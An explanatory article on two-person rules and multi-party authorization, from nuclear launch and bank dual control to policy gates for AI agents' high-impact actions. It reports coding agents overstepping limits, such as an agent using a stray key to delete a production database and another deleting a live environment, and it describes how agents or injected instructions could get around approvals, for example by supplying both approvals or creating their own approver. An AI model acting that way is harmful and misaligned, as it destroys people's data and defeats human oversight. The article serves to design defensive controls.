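# Two-person rules and multi-party authorization for high-impact actions by AI agents

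## What a two-person rule is and where it is used

A two-person rule prevents any party from carrying out a given action alone. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults and large payments, and software companies to changes in their code. In banking and computer security it is often called dual control, particularly where two people hold separate keys or passwords. Multi-party authorization is the general form, in which a system requires valid approvals from several parties before it acts. It often uses a quorum, meaning that approval from any M of N named approvers is enough, for example two out of three. Companies now give AI systems direct access to files, accounts and infrastructure, which raises the question of whether the most drastic actions these systems can take should require a second party's agreement.

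### One request, three arrangements

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its cloud computing bill. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools that let it act on files, accounts, systems or people. The agent finds a database with an uninformative name and almost no traffic, and asks to delete it. It is the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders, and traffic is low because it is three in the morning.

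The model can delete a database only by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool ("delete database") and gives the details the tool needs, such as which database and in which region. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs it with the company's credentials (its passwords and access keys) and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. The natural place for a check is after the model writes a request and before the software runs it. A policy gate is software that sits there, outside the agent, and holds an action back until it meets the gate's conditions.

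If the agent acts alone, the software runs the call immediately, without anyone's approval. Only the model's judgement and any limits the company has put on the agent's credentials can prevent the data loss.

Many agent products use a permission prompt instead. The software pauses, shows the request to the user who gave the agent its task, and waits for a click on "approve" or "deny". Often another button approves all later requests of the same kind. A user who knows the database will stop the deletion. Two parties agree to each approved step, but the user is not an independent reviewer, because they want their own task finished and may know nothing about the database beyond what the agent has just reported.

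In the third arrangement, the gate sends the request to a party who did not give the task, such as the engineer responsible for the databases or a separate automated system with its own access to the records. That party sees the exact command, looks up which applications depend on the database, finds last night's orders in it and refuses. The agent can propose something else, but it cannot carry out the deletion. If the engineer had agreed, the gate would have released only that action. Engineers call this binding, and it means the approval is void if the action changes.

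Only the last arrangement is a two-person rule in the full sense, with the agent as requester and the engineer as approver. An approver can err by letting a harmful action through (a missed harm) or by refusing a sound one (a false denial). How much the approver adds depends heavily on independence, the degree to which one party's errors are unrelated to the other's. Because the engineer's time is too valuable to spend on approving something like a file rename, the rule makes sense mainly for high-impact actions, those that would cause large, hard-to-undo harm if they were wrong.

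### Nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force sets out its version of the rule, the two-person concept, in unusual detail in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction numbered AFI 91-101. ("Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons.) The instruction, dated 26 March 2020, superseded AFI 91-104, which older descriptions of the rule cite. The Air Force amended AFI 91-101 in April 2022 and renamed it DAFI 91-101. It was still in force on 6 February 2026, when the commander of Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany issued *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026), which requires compliance with the two-person concept under Chapter 5 of the instruction. A month earlier, the Air Force had reissued the policy directive above the instruction, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), replacing only the directive's own 2019 edition.

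The stated aim in the 2020 text is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for anyone acting alone to do something wrong or unauthorized, whether by mistake or as sabotage, to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component (a specially certified part such as a missile guidance set). The U.S. Air Force's older *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) used more absolute wording, saying the concept was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do this. The newer wording is more realistic, because a second person makes wrong acts rarer and easier to notice but does not guarantee that none will happen.

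The U.S. Air Force enforces the two-person concept by location. Any area that contains a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component is a no-lone zone, where nobody may be alone with the opportunity to tamper with or damage the equipment. The Air Force defines opportunity as having the time and physical proximity needed to do so. Personnel must report a violation if a lone person had that opportunity, even if the person touched nothing. By the same test, a member of a team of more than two may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, as long as the compartment gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why.

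Each member of a two-person team must be certified under a personnel reliability program, know the surety requirements of the task, have completed the training, and be assigned to that particular task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so a person who cannot tell a right step from a wrong one does not count, however trustworthy. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The guard who controls entry to a zone may not serve as the second person for those inside it. A visitor who does not qualify needs two escorts who do. A team member who sees a wrong step must act at once to stop it and must report it, and a service member who neglects these duties commits an offence under military law. The instruction allows exceptions, including one for emergencies.

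The main weakness of a two-person rule is that the two people can collude. For some equipment, the Air Force addresses this with two further measures. Split-knowledge divides the information in a component so that neither an individual nor a two-person team can learn all of it. Split-handling divides physical access to the parts of the launch function in the same way.

The most familiar example of a two-person rule is the launch of a Minuteman, the land-based intercontinental missile of the United States. Two officers sit in an underground launch control center that is responsible for ten missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a Cold War center that is now a museum. After an alarm and a coded message over the loudspeaker, the officers would verify that the message was authentic, open a small red safe above the deputy commander's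 panel, and take out two launch keys. Such safes have two locks. In 2015, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MAF life*, both officers at a center in Montana still had to unlock the safe that held the launch authorization codes. Each officer at Delta One would put one key into his or her own console. The commander would read out the code letter by letter while the deputy verified and repeated it, and at the end of the countdown they would turn the keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

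The two members of the Delta One crew could not launch on their own, even if they both agreed to. Turning their keys counted as one vote, and a second had to come from another launch control center or an airborne command post. The whole sequence would have taken them less than five minutes.

New consoles replaced the separated keys in the mid-1990s and put the officers side by side, according to the Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. Because distance could no longer stop one officer from operating both controls, the designers made the launch switch work only when three other "cooperative" switches are operated at the same moment, which takes four hands. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, published by an Air Force public affairs office, still includes the requirement for votes from two separate crews.

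Requiring a second key also gives each key holder a veto, and the Air Force does not want one officer or one crew to be able to block an order from the president. Wiese writes that several launch control centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, and that an aircraft could send the launch command by radio if every crew in a missile field were compromised. The personnel reliability program screens both for people who might launch without an order and for people who might fail to turn the key when ordered. Anyone who designs a two-person rule has to decide how much weight a refusal carries, and here the designers gave it little once the order is genuine.

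Only the president can authorize a nuclear launch, and the president needs nobody's consent, so the two-person rule does not cover the decision itself. The crews are responsible for checking that the order is authentic, but not for judging whether it is wise or even sane. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, a missile officer, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

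The Air Force uses its second person for two different checks. A launch officer confirms that a command comes from the right source, while a member of a maintenance team judges whether an act is correct. In the case of the production database, only the second check would have caught the problem, because the request did come from the company's own agent, on a task that an authorized user had set.

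### Banking

Banks and finance departments call the rule maker-checker. When an invoice for 80,000 dollars arrives, a clerk, the maker, enters the payee, account number, amount and date, and the payment system stores the entry as pending. The clerk's login can create payments but not release them. A colleague, the checker, compares the entry with the invoice and with the supplier's details on file. If the account number has changed, a careful checker telephones the supplier using the number in the company's own records, because a forged invoice would carry a false one. Security engineers call this an out-of-band check, meaning confirmation through a channel that the requester does not control.

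If everything matches, the checker approves and the system releases the payment to the bank. Some firms have a third person release the payment, and many require another approval above a certain sum. If the checker corrects the amount, a sound system treats the checker as the new maker and sends the entry to someone else to check. At the end of the month, another employee compares the bank statement with the invoices.

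When every payment needs two people's approval, a clerk who wants to embezzle needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice if a clerk types an extra zero. Both protections depend on each person keeping their own login. If the checker gets tired of interruptions and lends the clerk a password, the records will still show two approvals for every payment, even though one person gave both.

Vaults and cryptographic keys call for something stronger, since there the two parties hold parts of the means of access. The simple method is a door with two locks and a keyholder for each. Another is to divide a combination, but cutting a secret in half weakens it. With an eight-digit combination an outsider faces 100,000,000 possibilities, while an employee who knows four of the digits faces only 10,000. For cryptographic keys there is a better way to split. Let the key K be a string of bits. One custodian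 receives a random string A of the same length, and the other receives

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Together the custodians recover the key, because A ⊕ B = K. Separately each holds a string that looks random and carries no information about K, so neither gains any advantage over an outsider. Related schemes produce N shares of which any M restore the key, which gives a quorum and spares the bank a crisis when one custodian is ill.

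### Software

In software, the usual form of the rule is code review. Suppose a programmer wants to change how an online shop calculates postage. This programmer, the author, edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a request to merge it into the main version, which handles customers' orders. The hosting platform shows the changes line by line, and automated tests run. Another programmer, the reviewer, reads the changes, asks questions, may ask for corrections, and eventually approves. If the company has switched on branch protection, the platform blocks the merge until someone other than the author has approved it. The merged code goes live immediately or with the next release.

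This gate is looser than the other two. The author often chooses the reviewer, usually a teammate. Much of the review discussion is about clarity and style, and administrators can often bypass the protection. Companies accept this partly because most bad merges are reversible. The team can restore the previous version to get the shop working again, although this doesn't correct orders that were priced wrongly in the meantime.

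The larger gap is that code review covers only changes to code. An engineer can connect directly to the production database and run a delete command without review, and so can an AI agent with the same credentials. A company that strictly reviews every line of code its agents write can still have the first of the three arrangements for its data, in which the agent acts alone.

### Two definitions from NIST

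The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two ideas that people confuse when they talk about "four eyes". It defines both in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls whose fifth revision appeared in 2020.

Under NIST's definition, dual authorization requires the presence and actions of at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized security procedures in the task at hand. Like the nuclear rule, it requires both people to be competent. In practice, an organization names certain privileged commands or other actions, and its systems carry them out only if two authorized people approve. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. The catalogue offers this control for deleting backups, among other actions. This is relevant to the opening case because a company can recover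 from the loss of a production database if its backups survive.

Separation of duties divides functions among different people or roles so that nobody can abuse authorized privileges without an accomplice. For example, NIST says that the people who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit records. More generally, different parties propose, approve, carry out and audit an action.

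An organization can have dual authorization without separation of duties, or the reverse. Two vault officers who have identical jobs and must both be present exercise dual authorization, but their duties are not separate. A firm in which one clerk pays the bills and another reconciles the accounts a month later has separate duties, but the second clerk checks only after the money has left. If an action can't be reversed, a later audit can't replace approval beforehand.

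### Common features, and the difference an AI agent makes

All three fields require a second party who is independent of the first, but the degree of independence varies widely. Two missile officers train together and share a shift underground, which is a reason to require the other vote from a different crew. A maker and checker may sit at neighbouring desks. All three fields also require competence, which the Air Force spells out and the other two mostly assume. Each backs the rule with a physical or technical barrier, such as a switch out of one person's reach, a login without the right to release a payment, or a platform that blocks unapproved merges. Each applies the rule only to a fairly short list of actions. The Air Force, for example, does not require two people for routine maintenance outside the no-lone zone.

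When the requester is an AI agent, the barrier has to consist entirely of credentials and software. Twelve feet of separation does not stop a program that can send commands to any machine it has access to. If the agent holds an administrator's password, or can operate the browser in which the approver is logged in, it can supply both halves of the approval itself. The Air Force's notion of opportunity applies well here. Even if an agent has a record of good behaviour, the company still needs to ask whether the agent *could* have deleted the database alone.

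Human requesters are also subject to safeguards that have no close equivalent for an agent. A clerk can lose a job or go to prison, and a service member faces military law and continuous screening. A company can test a model before using it, but the model's behavior depends on the text it reads, and an agent reads a lot of text from strangers. An instruction hidden in a web page or file may steer the agent into sending the approver a request that serves someone unknown to both the user and the approver.

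The approver's task is also harder with an AI agent. A nuclear maintenance team works from a written procedure, and someone checking a payment can compare it with an invoice. An agent improvises, so there may be no document that specifies its next step. The approver then has to work out what the step is for, often with nothing better to go on than the agent's own explanation. If the approver is itself a language model, it may not be an independent check, because two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

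Finally, a short list of covered actions is harder to write for an AI agent. A missile crew has one launch to guard, and a bank's payments all leave through a few known channels. An agent with general access to a company's systems can destroy a database by deleting it, overwriting it with blanks, letting its storage contract lapse or discarding its decryption key, and a rule that covers only delete commands would miss the last three.

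## Which agent actions should need a second approval

A policy gate needs a test to decide which tool calls to hold for approval. The test should catch harmful actions without sending approvers so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. For this test, companies mostly use a fixed list of operations, a threshold, a risk score, or some combination of these.

### Lists, thresholds and risk scores

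The company can write a fixed list of operations, such as "delete database" or "invite administrator", and have the gate hold every matching call. Anyone can read the list and predict what the gate will do. A list of commands will miss other routes to the same result, so it helps to list resources as well, much as the Air Force draws a no-lone zone around a weapon instead of listing the ways to tamper with it. For a database, this rule would hold any call that could destroy production data or cut off access to it. The company then needs an accurate record of which systems are in production. The database in the opening case had an uninformative name, so a gate that relies on labels should treat anything unlabelled as production.

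A threshold requires a second approval only above a set quantity, such as the number of records, the sum of money or the share of accounts affected. A shop might let an agent refund up to 200 dollars alone and require a colleague's approval above that. This keeps routine work moving, but the quantity has to reflect the possible harm. Counting operations can understate the harm, since deleting a storage volume is one operation no matter how many customers' data it holds. Counting rows can also understate it, since a table with twelve rows may hold the tax rates for every sale.

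*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends calculating a request's risk score from fixed properties (the kind of operation and the resource) and changing signals such as frequency, time of day, source location and recent anomalies. Suppose a company gives four points for a deletion, four for a production resource and one for a request outside working hours, and requires approval at six points or more. Deleting a test database at noon scores four and goes ahead without approval. Deleting the production database at three in the morning scores nine and needs approval. But if the company also subtracts four points for an agent with a clean record, the production deletion scores five and goes ahead without it. It is safer to keep a short list of operations that need approval whatever their score.

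### Why the agent should not make the decision

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval and never to delegate that decision to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). An agent that is wrong about what an action will do is also likely to be wrong about whether the action needs approval. If it mistakes a live database for an empty test copy, for example, it has no reason to ask for approval.

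An agent's own rating of a request's danger can also be manipulated. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. If the same agent had rated the danger of the request, the wording that made the deletion sound like housekeeping could also have lowered the rating.

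Using a separate language model to classify requests does not remove this problem. AWS points out that if the model reads the untrusted content that came with a request, that content can lead it to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS wants deterministic logic, meaning rules that always give the same answer for the same input, to make the final decision. A language model's rating is allowed only as an optional input, which the deterministic layer checks again. For instance, a company could let the model add an approval requirement but never remove one.

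Deterministic rules will hold some harmless calls and miss any danger that their designers did not describe. They work only if the agent cannot change them, so the Five Eyes agencies want companies to stop agents from modifying their own privileges. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision, so the gate has to check every call.

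### Approval tiers

AWS recommends two different sets of approval tiers for agent actions. Under *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, agents take low-risk, reversible actions autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. AWS's security guidance is stricter, allowing only read-only operations to proceed autonomously and requiring one reviewer even for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications (which would include a report to the authorities) need stricter approval, which can mean one reviewer, several reviewers or an out-of-band check.

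The two versions differ even on ordinary actions such as renaming a file. The security version requires a reviewer for a rename, although, according to the same page, sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. The first version is more practical for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day. However, its notify tier should exclude irreversible actions, because the operator may get the message after the damage is done.

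AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later requests that match it go through. These can make the stricter version workable, but a loose pattern can exempt a whole class of actions from the rule. AWS advises companies to tie each standing approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and to either exclude higher-risk operations or have reviewers reconfirm them regularly. Permission to delete files in one temporary folder would fit this advice, but permission to delete any file would be too broad.

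The Five Eyes agencies propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. They call for human review of system resets, network egress (data leaving the organization's network) and the deletion of critical records, and they want a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They set no numerical boundary between moderate and high stakes, and "network egress" taken literally could cover every web search, so each organization has to write its own list of actions that need a second approval. More broadly, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organization that follows this advice will need second approvals mainly when an agent goes outside its task.

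### What existing products cover

Several vendors already offer features that require a second approval, designed mainly for human staff. The payments company Stripe has extended its version, described in *Set up two-party approvals*, to agents. Microsoft offers Multi Admin Approval in Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' computers and phones. AWS and the office suite Google Workspace both have features called multi-party approval.

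| Product | Actions that a customer can put under approval | Further conditions | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Changes to bank accounts; new administrators; payments, refunds, credit notes and subscriptions; changes to approval rules. For agents only: payouts, outbound payments and transfers, currency conversion | Amount, type of requester, number of requests in a period | A designated reviewer other than the requester |
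| Microsoft Intune | Wiping, retiring or deleting devices; changes to apps, scripts, administrator roles and approval policies | None beyond the type of action | A different administrator from an approver group |
| Google Workspace | Changes to sensitive security settings, such as two-step verification and account recovery | None beyond the type of action | Another super administrator |
| AWS multi-party approval | Access to a protected backup vault | None beyond the type of action | A quorum from a named team |

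All four protect money, data or control over access. Stripe and Intune can also require approval for changes to the approval rules. Without that requirement, one administrator could switch a rule off, carry out the action and switch the rule back on.

Stripe lets a company give an agent its own API key (the credential a program uses to identify itself) and tag the key as an agent's. By default, an agent using a tagged key needs approval to issue refunds, cancel subscriptions, make payouts, convert currencies, or send outbound payments and transfers, although administrators can edit or delete these default rules. When an agent attempts one of these actions, Stripe returns an error and opens an approval request, which expires if nobody approves it within 14 days.

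Stripe can require approval for payouts and outbound transfers only when the request comes from a tagged key. If an agent found an untagged key with the necessary permissions in a stray file, it could make a payout without triggering any approval rule.

### Deletion: the PocketOS case

An agent found a stray key at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its systems for testing. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a key in an unrelated file and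 sent Railway a single delete request. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups in the same volume were gone.

The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site.

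Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in his account. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but concedes that Railway's process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious.

The agent already had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. But if this explanation is accurate, an instruction to ask before deleting production data would not have helped, because the agent did not think it was deleting any.

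The location of the approval check also mattered. A check on a "delete database" tool inside Cursor could have missed this request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway from the command line. Only Railway received every deletion request, whichever route it took. Requiring a second approval there would have stopped the deletion, provided that the agent could not also use the stray key to give that approval. Crane asks for a similar safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, made by text message, email or another channel.

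Railway chose to delay deletions instead of requiring a second approval. Its 48-hour grace period for deleting a volume used to cover only deletions made through its website. It now also covers deletions made by programs, and Railway delays the deletion of backups too. This takes less work than having someone review every deletion, and it makes most deletions reversible. But an application may still stop working as soon as it loses its database, and somebody has to notice in time, which may be harder if the 48 hours fall on a weekend. Once a delay is in place, second approval is most useful for operations that get around it, such as erasing data immediately or shortening the grace period.

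### Deletion: the Stryker attack

Human attackers did comparable damage six weeks before the PocketOS incident. On 11 March 2026 they used Intune, one of the products in the table, to wipe devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. A wipe command is useful when an employee loses a phone with company data on it. The attackers sent it to devices across the company, which disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping.

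Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Press reports give lower figures, with thousands of devices in Cybersecurity Dive and tens of thousands in Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. The most specific figure is nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, which an unnamed source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed* reproduces that site's report. This figure has a better basis than the attackers' claim, but it relies on that one source.

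On 18 March CISA (2026) urged organizations to require approval from a second administrative account for device wipes and other high-impact changes. It also recommended narrower administrator roles and login methods that resist phishing, drawing on advice Microsoft (2026) had published four days earlier. Microsoft had already extended its approval feature to wipes in May 2025, ten months before the attack.

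A second approval alone would probably not have stopped these attackers. In Intune, administrators cannot approve their own requests, and even a Global Administrator, the most powerful type of account in Microsoft's system, needs a different administrator's approval. An intruder with one account could therefore have requested a wipe but not carried it out, and the pending request might have alerted a colleague. However, TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites BleepingComputer's source, who said that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which would have given them two accounts. Intune accepts approvals only from members of an approver group, but a Global Administrator can normally add an account to a group. The attackers could then have requested the wipes from one account and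 approved them from the other.

The rule would have held only if creating an administrator and changing the approver group had also required a second person. CISA's advice covers changes to Intune's administrator roles, and Microsoft lets customers protect the approval policies themselves, but Global Administrator accounts belong to the wider Microsoft user directory, outside Intune. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* similarly argues that CISA's recommendations harden administrative access without fully addressing the broader architecture. A two-person rule for an AI agent would have the same weakness if the agent could create accounts and give them approval rights, because it could then create its own approver.

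### Large actions split into small ones

Wiping one lost phone is routine, so a company might reasonably require a second approval only for a request that covers more than 100 devices. An attacker can avoid that threshold by sending a separate request for each device. An agent can do the same unintentionally if its program loops through a list of devices.

A cumulative limit closes most of this gap. The gate keeps a running total of what it has released over some period and holds a new request if

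S + a > L,

where S is the total over the past 24 hours, a is the size of the new request and L is the limit. If BleepingComputer's figure is right, the Stryker attackers wiped about 440 devices a minute on average. At that speed, a limit of 50 wipes a day would have held further requests after about seven seconds.

Approval thresholds should account for the total an agent can pay out across many small refunds. Stripe's amount condition applies to each refund, and its rate condition counts the number of requests. Suppose a company requires approval for any refund above 500 dollars and for every refund after the twentieth in a day. An agent can still pay out 20 × 500 = 10,000 dollars a day without approval. A company that combines the two conditions should choose both numbers so that their product is an acceptable daily total.

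Percentage limits can also mislead. If a rule allows an agent to delete up to 1% of current accounts at a time, each deletion reduces the number from which the next 1% is calculated. After 69 such deletions, about half of the accounts are gone, because 0.99 to the power of 69 is about 0.5. The limit should be a percentage of the number of accounts at the start of the period.

The limit's period and scope also matter. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can use one day's limit at 23:59 and the next day's two minutes later, so a rolling 24-hour period is safer. If each agent has its own limit, ten agents can do ten times as much, so the gate should also keep a total for the system they act on. It must add each request to the total before releasing it, or several simultaneous requests could all be checked against the same outdated total and pass. Even then, an agent could wipe 49 devices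 a day under a daily limit of 50, or 1,470 in 30 days, which is a reason to add a monthly limit.

These limits will sometimes delay legitimate work. For example, a company replacing 2,000 laptops needs to wipe all the old ones. It can ask the second party to approve one batch that lists the exact devices, which is easier to check than 2,000 separate requests.

### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential means cancelling a password, key or login session. Suppose a security agent notices an administrator logging in at night from a new country and creating accounts. Revoking the login may stop an attack if it belongs to an intruder, but if the administrator is travelling and dealing with an emergency, it locks out the person trying to help. An intruder who controls the agent could also use the same command to shut out the rightful administrators. The tool call is identical in each case,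 so a fixed list of commands cannot distinguish between them.

According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), the company's recovery teams had to regain access to their own systems and remove the intruder. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations that use AI for cyber defence to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Requiring approval every time an agent revokes access would give an intruder more time, so the requirement has to depend on whose access the agent would revoke and how easily someone could restore it.

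A workable rule could let the agent suspend one ordinary employee's login immediately and notify the security team. If the agent is wrong, the team reverses the suspension and the employee loses some time. Permanently deleting the account would need a second approval, and so would revoking an administrator's access or a key that other software depends on. Revoking the key behind an online shop's payments, for example, could stop all sales. A cumulative limit on suspensions would prevent an agent from suspending employees one after another until nobody can work.

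The gate should also refuse any revocation that would leave fewer active approvers than the quorum requires. If a company requires two out of three administrators to agree, and an agent revokes the access of two, the third cannot approve anything alone, including restoring the other two. A company can also prepare for a lockout by naming approvers whose logins do not depend on the affected account. With AWS's multi-party approval for backups, for example, the named team can open the protected vault from another account when the owner has lost access to the original one.

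## Who counts as a second party

Suppose a rule requires two approvals, and an agent proposes an action that the engineer who set its task then approves. Whether they count as two parties depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. If it is meant to catch the agent's mistakes, the engineer is a second party, since the engineer may notice them. The agent adds little protection against a careless or dishonest engineer, because its job is to do what the engineer asks. An intruder who takes over the engineer's account can use the agent too. Only someone outside the pair offers protection in all of these cases, so it is safer to count the agent and the person who set its task as one party.

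### The Kiro outage

Amazon introduced Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025, according to Gizmodo. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings on which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays its account. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a sensible repair in a test copy, but in production it leaves customers without service until the rebuilding is finished.

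According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it. The newspaper said the same of another incident, involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told its reporters that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

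Amazon rejects much of this in a post titled, according to GeekWire, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company told The Stack that an engineer was using a role (a named bundle of permissions) with "broader permissions than expected". The outage affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says no customer inquired about the outage. In the post, Amazon calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower statement from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which does not rule out an incident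 that customers never saw.

The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, and Amazon has a product to protect, but their accounts differ mostly over who was to blame. Both describe an agent working with an engineer's permissions, which were enough to take down a production service. Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action, but neither Amazon nor The Decoder reports whether it asked before this deletion. Even if it did, it would have asked only the engineer whose task it was.

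Amazon's explanation supports counting the engineer and the agent as one party. If the deletion was the user's error, it was the engineer's act, and it should have required a colleague's approval, as an engineer's changes normally do. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error but objects that an AI agent made this one. That objection matters little for a two-person rule, which should hold the deletion for approval whether a person or an agent proposes it.

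After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who is a "peer", or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. It also matters what the peer reviews. A colleague who approves an engineer's request to work in production for the afternoon has not seen any of the commands that will be run. An agent using that engineer's role could still delete the environment while complying with the requirement. The requirement would have stopped Kiro only if the peer had refused access or had to approve the deletion itself.

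### Amazon's March memo

Amazon was in the news again in March 2026 over problems with its retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, devoted a regular weekly meeting to the incidents.

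The Financial Times obtained an email from Treadwell and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the reference to generative AI disappeared from the document before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. In documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

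Amazon denies the report of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims. Given this denial, the senior sign-off rule is a press report about an internal memo, not an established Amazon policy.

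Reports give more detail about a different Amazon measure. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers must get two reviews of a change and document it before deployment. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives roughly the same number of systems and lists ordering and payments among them. As reported, the reset applies to changes to these systems whether or not AI helped to write them. Amazon could therefore have required more reviews from everyone while truthfully denying that it had a special rule for users of AI.

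The reset is also easier to enforce than a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, which depends on engineers declaring the assistance because a reviewer often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote ten lines of code. The sign-off rule might not have covered the wiki incident, in which a person acted on the tool's advice. But the reported rule did specify the second party's competence, much as the Air Force does for its maintenance teams, and this matters because two reviews from colleagues who don't know the payment system may be less useful than one from an engineer who does.

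### GitHub's rule for its coding agent

GitHub, which hosts code for software teams, sets rules in its product for who may approve an agent's work. A user can assign its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, an issue, which is a short note describing a bug or a wanted feature. The agent makes the changes on a branch and opens a pull request, which is a request to merge them. Because Copilot is the author of the pull request, the user who assigned the task could act as the required reviewer unless GitHub made an exception.

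Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, and that another reviewer must approve it. While the agent was in public preview, GitHub did not let users approve a pull request at all if they had initiated it by assigning the issue to Copilot. A later version of the rule let them approve it but did not count the approval, and explicitly applied to users who had asked Copilot to create the pull request. The current wording omits that condition and says only "your approval". Read together with the earlier versions, it still means the approval of the person who asked for the change.

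The exception matters most if that person is dishonest. Suppose an employee wants to plant a back door in the company's login page. Without the exception, the employee could ask Copilot to write the code, then approve it as an apparently separate reviewer and merge it without involving a colleague. The exception requires another reviewer to approve the code before it can be merged.

GitHub's instructions do not cover reviewers who also instruct the agent. GitHub advises users who want corrections to mention Copilot in a comment on the pull request. Suppose one engineer assigns a task, and a colleague reviewing the result tells Copilot to rewrite part of it and then approves the new version. The colleague has approved code written to their own instructions, while the first engineer, whose approval does not count, has no reason to look again. A stricter rule would treat everyone who has instructed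 the agent on a change as a requester of that change.

Agents from other vendors raise a similar problem. If a company gives such an agent its own account, a platform that only compares account names will accept the person who started the agent's task as an independent reviewer. The company then has to record who started each task and prevent that person from approving the result.

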